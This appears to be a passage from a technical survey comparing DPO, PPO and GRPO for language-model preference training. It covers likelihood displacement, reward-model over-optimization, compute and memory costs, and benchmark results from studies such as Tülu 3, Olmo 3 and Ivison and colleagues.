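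This happens because a language model's last layer scores each token by comparing that token's vector with the network's internal state, and DPO pushes the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose each vector is one number that measures agreement: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, the difference is +1, which points towards agreement. The update therefore raises the score of "Yes", lowers that of "No", and lowers that of "Never" twice as fast. The loss falls because the score of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", even though the model is now more likely to answer "Yes".

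For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of how similar the two responses look to the network. Let H_w be the sum of the internal states over the chosen response, and H_l the same sum over the rejected one. Their score, called CHES, is

CHES = H_w · H_l − |H_w|²

A higher score means the two responses in a pair are more similar, and it predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. In a test on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by the size of the fall. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other predicted the fall poorly.

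The consequences can be serious for safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses per unsafe prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct and labelled refusals as preferable. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals. Although the DPO training was meant only to make the model refuse, it lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, with a similar fall on new prompts. Because the pairs came from the model itself, this result shows that using the policy's own responses at the start of training doesn't prevent the problem.

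Adding a supervised term that directly raises the chosen response's probability prevented the fall in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, worked better and raised the refusal rate further. A separate dataset of more varied, human-labeled responses also avoided the problem. This suggests that developers should choose pairs whose responses clearly differ. Similarity between responses may also help explain the SafeRLHF results, since Razin and colleagues found that pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals each lowered the refusal rate. Xu and colleagues' filters removed pairs like these.

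A fall in the chosen response's probability isn't always a bad sign, however. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference model, and the average log-ratio over such samples is

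average of log( π / π_ref ) = −KL(π_ref, π)

Almost any change to the policy therefore lowers this average. In their experiments, quality first rose as the likelihood of the chosen responses fell, and declined only after the likelihood had fallen too far.

Reinforcement learning has a related problem. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that GRPO can lower the probability of correct responses, or barely raise it, when it penalizes incorrect ones. In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), which trained models to answer questions using a search tool, this effect reinforced itself. Shortly before collapse, a single update made correct responses less likely for more than half of the samples. Online methods still have an advantage over offline DPO, because a bad response that gains probability will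 eventually appear in a rollout and receive a low reward, but these results show that this can happen too late to prevent collapse.

### Over-optimization with both methods

A policy can get worse even when its training shows no visible fault. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this happens to policies trained against a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Since human judgements are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and optimised a policy against each using PPO or best-of-N. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score, which served as the true reward, rose and then fell.

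Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The true reward R, measured from zero at the start, followed these curves:

best-of-N: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two curves, and b is unrelated to DPO's β. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it. The second curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.3, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 106. Lowering b to 0.25 moves the peak to a KL divergence of about 403 and raises peak quality by more than 60%, so a modest improvement in the reward model can allow much more training.

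In the reinforcement learning runs, larger reward models had a smaller coefficient b and almost the same coefficient a. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher score but peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier but brought no measurable gain in true reward at a given KL divergence, which weakens the argument that the penalty gives PPO special protection. Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their settings.

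DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its output quality declines in a way similar to PPO's. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. When β allowed the policy to move far, the best policy often appeared after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

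The reinforcement learning curve also fitted these results when GPT-4's win rate replaced the true reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, did about equally well, so the rise and fall in win rate is better supported than the exact formula. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately, and the largest was more resistant. IPO over-optimized less than DPO or SLiC, and showed little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters.

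Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the weakness in Xu and colleagues' three-response example, where DPO's loss can be at its minimum while most of the probability is on a response that nobody has judged. They add that two contradictory judgements of the same pair can have this effect. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

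These two sets of experiments can't settle which method over-optimizes sooner, because they used different models, tasks and measures of quality. The Google DeepMind comparison in the previous section is fairer, because it used the same loss for online and offline training, and online training reached a higher peak. The causes suggest different remedies for the two methods. With PPO, a developer can use a larger reward model without enlarging the policy. In DPO, the policy is also the reward model, so a developer can't enlarge one without the other.

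Developers also can't easily tell from DPO's own measurements when to stop training. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between a policy's win rate and either its training loss or its implicit reward's accuracy in ranking pairs. PPO's reward is no more reliable, since it kept rising in Gao and colleagues' experiments after true quality had begun to fall. With either method, a developer has to save the policy at intervals and have people or an independent model judge its responses. For DPO, those checks need to begin well before the end of the first pass through the data.

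## What each method costs in compute

DPO needs less compute than PPO, but how much less depends on the measure. PPO uses nearly three times as many arithmetic operations per response. In recent projects, reinforcement learning has used about 5 to 145 times as many GPU-hours (running time multiplied by the number of chips) as DPO. Much of the difference comes from generating responses, which takes up a far larger share of the time than of the arithmetic.

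### Counting operations

Suppose every network has N parameters and every response has L tokens. A network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token. Training adds a backward pass, which computes the gradient and takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about 6N per token. This count leaves out the prompt and the extra work of attending to earlier tokens in long texts.

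For each preference pair, DPO trains the policy on two responses and runs the frozen reference model on both. PPO has to generate a response and then process it with four networks:

| Step | DPO, per pair | PPO, per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the response | – | 2NL |
| Recompute the policy's probabilities | – | 2NL |
| Compute the reference model's probabilities | 4NL | 2NL |
| Score with the reward model | – | 2NL |
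| Predict with the value model | – | 2NL |
| Update the policy | 12NL | 6NL |
| Update the value model | – | 6NL |
| **Total** | **16NL** | **22NL** |

PPO's training code usually recomputes the policy's probabilities because the generation and training software compute them differently. DPO uses 8NL per response, which is half its compute per pair, and PPO uses 22NL per response.

PPO also needs a reward model, and training one takes 12NL per preference pair. With one rollout for every pair in the dataset, the whole PPO pipeline takes 34NL per pair, about twice as much as DPO. With two rollouts per pair, so that the policy trains on as many responses as in DPO, it takes 56NL, or 3.5 times as much. Sharing the reward model among several policies would divide the 12NL among them, but the rollouts take more compute than the reward model.

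In PPO, each extra update pass over the same rollouts adds 12NL, so four passes take 58NL per rollout. That is only 14.5NL per pass, because the responses are generated and scored once, but the later updates use slightly stale data. In DPO, the reference model's probabilities never change, so a developer can store them during the first pass over the data. That pass still takes 16NL, but later ones take 12NL.

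Smaller reward and value models save more compute. With 6 billion parameters in each of these models and 175 billion in the policy, as in InstructGPT, the three steps that involve them shrink from 10NL to about 0.3NL, where N is the size of the policy. A rollout then takes 12.3NL in total.

### Memory

In a common setup, training a network takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for its weights, gradients and the running averages that the optimiser keeps. A frozen network takes about 2 bytes per parameter. DPO trains one network and keeps one frozen, so it needs 18 bytes per policy parameter, or 126 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters. PPO trains two networks and keeps two frozen, which doubles this to 252 GB when all four are the same size. Both methods also need working memory for intermediate results. A large GPU of the kind researchers used in 2023 and 2024 holds 80 GB.

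*Efficient RLHF* (2023) estimates a total of the same order, about 220 GB for PPO on Llama 7B. LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, reduced this to 68 GB. Letting the networks share weights then freed enough memory to process four samples at a time instead of one, which cut the time per sample from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds.

DPO can also be run with less memory. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report from the Allen Institute for AI, describes doing this for its 70-billion-parameter model by storing the reference model's probabilities in advance and processing the chosen and rejected responses separately. In tests on a Llama 3.1 model, the training losses were almost the same as with the standard method.

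### Why generation takes so long

When a network scores or trains on a finished response, it can process all the tokens at once. During generation it has to produce tokens one at a time, and the GPU has to read all the network's weights from memory for each one.

A model with 8 billion parameters stored in 2 bytes each takes up 16 GB. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3,350 GB per second from memory, so reading the weights to generate one token takes at least 4.8 milliseconds. The chip could perform nearly 5 trillion operations in that time, but generating the token takes only 16 billion, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

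Generating many responses together is faster because each read of the weights serves all of them. In *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), one part of the system produced 103 tokens per second while working on a single response, and another produced 1,453 per second while working on 24. But even large batches often leave capacity unused. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) puts ordinary PPO at 84 operations per byte read during generation on Nvidia H800 chips, which can perform roughly 300 per byte.

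Batches also shrink as responses finish. In the chatbot conversations that Wang and colleagues used, the median response had 378 tokens, but one in twenty had more than 1,373. Near the end of each generation step, the GPUs are working on only a few long responses, and in the simplest systems the update can't start until the last one is done.

The share of time spent generating responses depends mainly on their length. Wang and colleagues report more than 68% for PPO with all four networks. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a code model and 91% for a mathematics model with responses of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports 49% on a workload with shorter responses and 58% on a version with long chains of thought.

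*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that generation's share of the time varied widely between two stages of reinforcement learning. In the short first stage, generation took 37% of the time for a model with 8 billion parameters and 23% for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. In the second stage, it took 81% and 87%. The larger model's responses in that stage averaged about 3,700 tokens, but some reached the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time.

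In PPO, updating the model can take longer than generating responses. Tülu 3 reports training a model with 405 billion parameters using PPO and verifiable rewards. Each step took about 550 seconds of generation on 16 GPUs and 1,500 seconds of training on the other 240. Responses had at most 1,024 tokens, which limited generation time, and updating a model of that size across 30 machines is slow.

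### Measured run times

*Tulu 3* provides the most direct comparison of PPO and DPO. PPO with a learned reward model took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. With eight GPUs per machine, PPO used about 448 GPU-hours and DPO about 32, a ratio of 14. The project's final 8-billion-parameter reward model took another 9 hours on eight H100s. Adding those 72 GPU-hours to PPO's total raises the ratio to about 16.

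This ratio is several times the one in the operation count. Slow generation probably explains part of the difference, and the amount of training explains some of the rest, since PPO used 300,000 rollouts. The larger ratio therefore applies to these two recipes, not to PPO and DPO in general.

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly compare DPO with methods related to GRPO, which have no value model. The most detailed are in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026), which reports the H100 hours for each stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models. Each size has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which reasons at length first.

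| Model | DPO (GPU-hours) | RL, generating | RL, updating | RL total ÷ DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 225 | 3,305 | 472 | 17 |
| 32B Instruct | 775 | 2,853 | 2,853 | 7 |
| 7B Think | 286 | 4,880 | 4,880 | 34 |
| 32B Think | 661 | 68,500 | 27,400 | 145 |

The Think models' rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the GPUs that updated the policy were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for rollouts. The Instruct rows are more relevant to ordinary preference training, where responses are a few hundred tokens long. They still don't measure PPO with a learned reward model, because much of the reward came from programs that checked the answers. Adding a value model would have further increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

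Two smaller projects from 2026 found gaps of similar size. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), three passes over the training data with LoRA took 11.0 hours for supervised fine-tuning and 32.6 hours for DPO, each on one H100. That threefold difference is close to the ratio of about 2.7 expected from the operation counts (16NL against 6NL). GRPO took about 80 hours on two to four H100s, or five to ten times as many GPU-hours as DPO. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards used 1,697 GPU-hours, while continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation together used 327.

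Whether these differences matter depends on the compute used in the rest of training. OpenAI used 3,640 petaflop/s-days to pretrain the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning took another 4.9 and PPO took 60, including the work on ordinary pretraining text that OpenAI mixed into the updates. PPO thus added less than 2% to the pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning now takes a larger share in some models. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, it used about 9% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, while DPO used less than 0.1%.

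### Making reinforcement learning cheaper

GRPO drops the value model, which saves 8NL per rollout and leaves 14NL with a learned reward model, or 12NL with a verifiable reward that takes almost no compute. However, it needs several responses to each prompt, and a group of eight takes 112NL with a learned reward model. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as Gholipour and colleagues point out, the policy learns nothing from them. This often happens when prompts are too easy or too hard.

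Better software has probably saved more compute than changes to the algorithm. *HybridFlow* (2024) introduced the widely used training system verl and reported that it ran 1.53 to 20.57 times as fast as earlier systems, depending on the model and the number of GPUs. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that vLLM, a program built for generation, produced responses from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as a popular training library. Old run times for PPO may therefore reflect the software used more than the method.

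Speculative decoding speeds up generation further. A small model predicts the next few tokens, and the policy checks all of them in a single forward pass, keeping those it accepts. A correct implementation doesn't change the distribution of responses. Wang and colleagues tested an adaptive version with Llama 3.1 8B on eight Nvidia L40S GPUs. Generation was about 2.1 times as fast as with verl, but the whole run was only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast, because the other steps took as long as before. If generation takes 68% of the training time, even instant generation would make training only about three times as fast.

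Another approach is asynchronous training, which generates responses and updates the policy at the same time. In a synchronous system with separate GPUs for the two jobs, one group sits idle while the other works. Noukhovitch and colleagues instead generated the next batch while training on the previous one, so each update used responses from a policy one step old. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with online DPO on eight H100s, using one for generation and seven for updates. The asynchronous run took 38% less time than the synchronous run, and both had a 57.2% win rate against human-written responses.

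Generation and training rarely take equally long, so some GPUs still wait. With a policy of 2.8 billion parameters on four A100s, the generating GPU was idle half the time. Using this time to sample four responses per prompt instead of two, and training on the best and the worst, halved the number of training steps and made the run 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous one. However, the policy moved further from the SFT model to reach the same win rate. When generation was slower than training, the policy could be updated several times on each batch, but this also increased the KL divergence.

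PPO benefits less from this than online DPO does. In the same study, PPO did best when every response was fresh, but its win rate fell much more than online DPO's as the responses became older. The choice of algorithm therefore affects compute indirectly, through how old the responses can be before quality drops too far.

Semi-online DPO prepares all of an interval's responses in parallel, and it did about as well as online DPO on mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 GPUs for training and 8 for generation in most of their experiments.

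### What DPO's price leaves out

The figure of 16NL excludes the compute needed to produce the preference pairs. Generating both responses with a model as large as the policy adds 4NL, and judging them with another model of the same size adds a further 4NL. A stronger judge with ten times as many parameters would use 40NL to process the two responses, which is more than DPO training itself uses.

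PPO's reward model needs the same preference pairs as DPO, so including the compute for producing them narrows the relative gap. With one rollout per pair and the large judge, the total is 60NL for DPO and 78NL for PPO, a ratio of 1.3 instead of 2.1. When people label the pairs, compute may cost less than the labels for either method.

Generating the preference pairs can take a lot of compute. *Olmo 3* (2025), the models' technical report, describes 200,000 prompts for the Think models' DPO stage. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses, with their full reasoning, and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The 661 GPU-hours in the table don't include this generation. Morrison and colleagues count it separately, in a total of about 4.9 million GPU-hours on older AMD chips. That total also covers data for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so DPO's share is unknown.

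Training on fresh samples removes much of DPO's compute saving over PPO. Online or iterative DPO takes 24NL per pair if the policy generates two responses and a reward model of equal size scores them. That is a little over half of the 44NL PPO takes for two rollouts, and most of the difference comes from having no value model. If the policy generates eight responses and trains on the best and worst, the compute rises to 48NL per pair. Training the reward model takes additional compute.

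Failed runs and experiments are another omission. In the CantoneseLLM project, failed attempts raised the cost of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards from 1,697 to 2,472 GPU-hours. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues recorded all the experiments that came before the final runs:

| Stage | Final runs (GPU-hours) | Including experiments |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,947 | 67,269 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,412,630 |

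Reinforcement learning used 59 times as much compute as DPO in the final runs, but 21 times as much with the experiments included. The team evaluated many candidate versions of DPO, and those experiments used more than 30 times as much compute as the final DPO runs. A single DPO run takes little compute, but finding the right data and settings can take many runs.

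## Which method gives better models under equal conditions

When PPO and DPO start from the same model and use the same preference pairs, PPO usually produces the better policy, but switching to a better preference dataset often helps more than switching from DPO to PPO. In the broadest comparison, from 2024, PPO led by an average of 0.7 points. The gap was larger on programming tasks, where tests check the answers, and on chat benchmarks judged by a language model. One large project, however, found DPO slightly better.

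Under otherwise equal conditions, PPO uses more compute and has more settings to tune, so a gap in scores isn't always due to the algorithm.

### Dialogue and safety

In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which the original DPO experiments had also used. All their policies started from Llama 2 7B. They used advantage normalisation, large batches and a moving reference model to improve PPO, and they also ran iterative DPO with a learned reward model.

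GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 42% of comparisons with DPO, preferred DPO's in 30%, and rated 28% as ties. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36% and lost 28%, with 36% ties. Both margins are modest. If GPT-4 made only 100 comparisons, two equally good models would show a gap at least as large as 42 to 30 by chance about one time in five.

A reward model not used in training gave PPO an average score of 0.718, iterative DPO 0.678, ordinary DPO 0.611 and the SFT model 0.532. On this measure, iterative DPO, which adds new responses and a reward model, closed more than 60% of the gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. But when GPT-4 compared each policy's responses with the dataset's chosen responses, PPO won 57% of the time and both versions of DPO won 55%.

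PPO's advantage was clearer on SafeRLHF, the dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. With policies based on Llama 1 7B, 98.6% of PPO's responses were safe and its helpfulness score was 0.66, while DPO scored 93.1% and −2.70. PPO also did better on both measures with Llama 2, but the main comparison there used the DPO model trained without pairs of two safe responses, which was safer but much less helpful than the version trained with them. PPO still beat that more helpful version on both measures when both started from the same fine-tuned model.

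More recent evidence on safety is mixed. In a small 2026 experiment by Shi and colleagues, which method did better depended on whether they restricted the policy or the reward model.

### Programming tasks

Xu and colleagues used test cases instead of a reward model for the programming problems in APPS. For iterative DPO, the starting model wrote five programs per problem, and the tests determined which were correct. If none were, the researchers used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model solved within five attempts.

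| Starting model | Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 7B | SFT | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| | Iterative DPO | 20.9 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| | PPO | 29.4 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Code Llama 13B | SFT | 33.7 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
| | Iterative DPO | 33.0 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| | PPO | 36.4 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| Code Llama 34B | SFT | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| | Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| | PPO | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

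PPO beat iterative DPO at every model size and difficulty level. With the 34-billion-parameter model, PPO solved about twice as many interview problems and more than twice as many competition problems. Iterative DPO never improved on the SFT model, and PPO did so only at the larger sizes. At 7 billion parameters, PPO did slightly worse than the SFT model it started from.

The gap was wider on CodeContests. Each model generated 1,000 programs per problem, which were run on the public tests, and ten were then submitted for the hidden tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, the SFT model 15.2%, iterative DPO 3.2% and ordinary DPO none. Ordinary DPO had trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and it may have failed because these looked quite unlike the model's own. Iterative DPO trained mostly on the model's own programs, with nearly perfect labels, so its failure must have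 another cause.

DPO's loss function may not be the cause of its weaker results. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO, whose responses were refreshed throughout training, matched GRPO on mathematics problems.

These are the largest gaps in favour of PPO, but the reward came from running the programs, so they aren't evidence for a learned reward model. They support reinforcement learning for tasks where a program can check the answer. For tasks that need preference data, experiments in which the reward model learned from the preference pairs are more relevant.

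### Five preference datasets

Ivison and colleagues compared PPO and DPO in 2024 using Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2. For each of five datasets, they trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO, whose reward model was trained on the same pairs. They capped the datasets at 60,908 pairs and tested the policies on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The SFT model's average was 56.8. The last four columns of the table below show PPO's score minus DPO's.

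| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| Helpful and Harmless | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
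| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 |

PPO had a higher average than DPO on all five datasets, and its mean lead of 0.7 points is only just statistically significant. Coding is the only category in which PPO scored higher on every dataset. Its lead in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers often preferred unsafe answers. Training on their votes lowered safety from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. On the other datasets, PPO was no safer than DPO. Most of the reasoning gain comes from Nectar, the dataset on which PPO also lost the most truthfulness. In factuality and instruction following, the methods differed by 0.1 points on average.

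Part of PPO's gain in reasoning may come from a change in style. Ivison and colleagues noticed that the PPO policies were far more likely than the DPO policies to work through a problem step by step, even when the prompt contained no example of this.

### Better data against a better algorithm

The choice of dataset mattered much more than the choice between PPO and DPO. When Ivison and colleagues trained DPO on 14 datasets, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The best dataset, UltraFeedback, raised the instruction-following score from 44.2 to 52.8 and the truthfulness score from 56.6 to 69.3. Size alone explained little of the difference, since 9,270 pairs from the HelpSteer dataset did about as well as 158,530 from Helpful and Harmless.

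The method of deriving preference labels could matter as much as the choice of algorithm. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 gives each response an overall score and separate scores for aspects such as truthfulness. Choosing the preferred response by the average of the separate scores, instead of the overall score, raised DPO's result from 60.3 to 61.0. This 0.7-point gain matches PPO's mean lead over DPO and takes no extra training compute.

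It is less clear what makes a dataset good. Ivison and colleagues built three sets of 10,000 pairs, with responses from strong, middling and weak models respectively. The resulting average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, and they concluded that accurate judgements matter more than good responses. By contrast, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* finds that DPO's results depend mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and less on the quality of the rejected ones.

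### Larger reward models and different prompts

Ivison and colleagues also tested whether PPO benefits from a larger reward model or from extra unlabelled prompts. They trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from several datasets. They tested each reward model directly with RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks pairs of responses correctly, and with best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model, then ran PPO with it.

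| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

Every change improved the reward model on both direct tests, but only using the 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback improved the policy. It raised the policy's average score by 0.6 points, mostly through a 5-point gain on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Developers therefore can't assume that a better score on a reward-model benchmark will produce a better policy. PPO also worked with a weaker KL penalty when it used the larger reward model, which made it easier to tune.

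Extra prompts helped when they closely matched the test. With prompts from the GSM8K training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO reached 62% on GSM8K, compared with 46% for the SFT model. The smaller reward model trained on UltraFeedback gave worse results with mathematics prompts than with UltraFeedback's prompts, perhaps because it scored responses to unfamiliar prompts inaccurately.

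Using a broader mixture of mathematics, coding and general prompts for PPO didn't raise the overall average. With Tülu 2 and the larger UltraFeedback reward model, the average went from 62.8 to 62.4. With Llama 3 8B, it fell from 65.8 to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3, and the reasoning score fell from 60.8 to 40.6. Ivison and colleagues don't explain this drop. The result shows that PPO can lose the benefit of a good preference dataset if the prompts don't suit the reward model or the policy.

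With the ordinary prompts, PPO also beat DPO on Llama 3 8B. DPO averaged 64.1, PPO with an 8-billion-parameter reward model 64.9, and PPO with the 70-billion-parameter one 65.8. These figures come from Ivison and colleagues' results table. They write in the text that DPO performed better than PPO here, but the table fits their other experiments.

### A project where DPO kept up

*Tulu 3*, published later in 2024 by the same institute, reached a different result. The team started with an early SFT model that had an average score of 55.7 and trained it on UltraFeedback with several methods. Ordinary DPO scored 55.2, and PPO scored 54.5 and 55.5 with two strengths of the KL penalty, so neither method improved on the starting model. Length-normalised DPO scored highest, at 57.3. It divides each response's log-ratio by the number of tokens, so that a long response doesn't get a large log-ratio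 just because it has more tokens.

The comparison gave length-normalised DPO an advantage, because the team tried six settings for it, two for PPO and one for ordinary DPO. Its six scores ranged from 46.8 to 57.3. Reducing training from three passes over the data to one, with everything else unchanged, raised its score from 53.4 to 57.3, but the team never tried a single pass with ordinary DPO. That gain is more than five times PPO's mean lead in the study by Ivison and colleagues.

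Later in the project, the team compared the two methods more carefully. They trained a reward model on the pairs they had used for DPO, and ran PPO on the same prompts with different KL penalties and learning-rate schedules. PPO's average stayed slightly below DPO's, despite using about 14 times as many GPU-hours. The team trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and thought that more compute or tuning might well have improved PPO.

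The preference data may explain the difference from the earlier study. Some of Tülu 3's pairs contained responses from its own SFT model, which the team found improved DPO. This could have removed part of PPO's usual advantage, but the team didn't test this. Data again had the larger effect. Replacing UltraFeedback with the final mixture improved DPO's average by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter model.

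### One reward model with three algorithms

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compares DPO, PPO and GRPO using the same reward model and about 7,500 prompts from real conversations. For DPO, each starting model generated eight responses per prompt, and the reward model's scores determined the preference pairs. DPO therefore began with samples from its own policy but generated no more during training, while PPO and GRPO kept generating new responses.

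The study fine-tuned four models on answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, then applied each algorithm to them. The table gives averages over seven benchmarks for the versions that answered directly.

| Starting model | SFT | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3 | 34.5 | 36.5 | 40.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29.0 | 33.7 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.2 | 40.0 | 45.5 | 45.1 |
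| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 32.0 | 34.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 |

PPO scored 2.0 to 5.5 points higher than DPO. In a second set of runs, where the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, PPO scored 1.9 to 5.5 points higher. GRPO scored higher than PPO in seven of the eight comparisons, so PPO's value model wasn't necessary for the gain over DPO.

Nearly all of PPO's advantage was in chat. Averaged over the eight comparisons, it led DPO by 7.4 points on the three chat benchmarks, which use language models as judges. The lead was 1.5 points on a test of general knowledge, 0.4 on questions about less well-known facts, and zero on IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. One of the chat benchmarks is scored from −100 to 100, so it has more influence on the overall average than the others.

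On IFEval, an easier test of precise instructions, DPO was ahead by almost 5 points on average. The gap was largest for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with reasoning, where DPO scored 69.3 and PPO 54.9. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the poor results on IFEval to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a response obeys instructions such as "do not use commas". An algorithm that optimises this reward more strongly will then produce a model that follows such instructions less well.

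The settings may account for part of PPO's lead in chat. Bhaskar and colleagues set PPO's KL coefficient to 0.001 and DPO's β to 0.1, and in most runs PPO's learning rate was about three times DPO's. These choices left PPO much freer to move away from the SFT model. The team says it didn't tune the settings extensively.

The results were less consistent without supervised fine-tuning. With the base version of Llama, PPO averaged 23.2 and DPO 6.8. With the base version of Qwen, DPO averaged 21.6 and PPO 8.3, which was below Qwen's 11.9 before training. GRPO reached 33.5 on Qwen with the same reward model and prompts, so PPO or its settings caused the low score, not the reward.

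### Reasoning and research agents

Li's mathematics experiments show why online training shouldn't be judged by a single algorithm or model size. The GRPO variant that beat DPO by 9 points at 1.5 billion parameters was one of three. Another, evaluated partway through training, reached 39.6% on GSM8K, below DPO's 49.1%, and the third collapsed to 5.2%. Supervised fine-tuning also beat DPO at this size, with 54.4%.

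At 7 billion parameters, SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, rose from last among the offline methods to first, with 85.8%. DPO scored 83.9% and supervised fine-tuning 76.4%. No online method was run at this size, so it's unclear whether online training's 9-point lead would have held. The choice of method had little effect on general ability. At 1.5 billion parameters, the methods' averages across three general reasoning benchmarks differed by less than half a point.

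Online training is harder for research agents, which answer difficult questions by searching the web over many steps, because each rollout calls outside search services that cost money and can fail. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that offline training is enough to build a strong agent. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 examples of successful research. They then had the fine-tuned model attempt further questions several times each, scored the attempts with a language model, and paired the two best with the two worst. DPO on about 21,000 of these pairs improved the agent on all six benchmarks.

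The improvements ranged from 1.0 to 3.9 points. The largest was on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. The reported percentages are consistent with a 103-question test, on which 3.9 points is four more correct answers.

After DPO, the agent scored 26.6% on a Chinese web-search benchmark, slightly above the 25.5% of WebSailor-32B, a much larger agent trained with online reinforcement learning. But supervised fine-tuning alone had already brought it to 24.2%, so most of this result came from the training examples, not DPO. The agent scored higher than WebExplorer-8B, an agent of similar size that had online training, on three of six benchmarks and lower on the rest.

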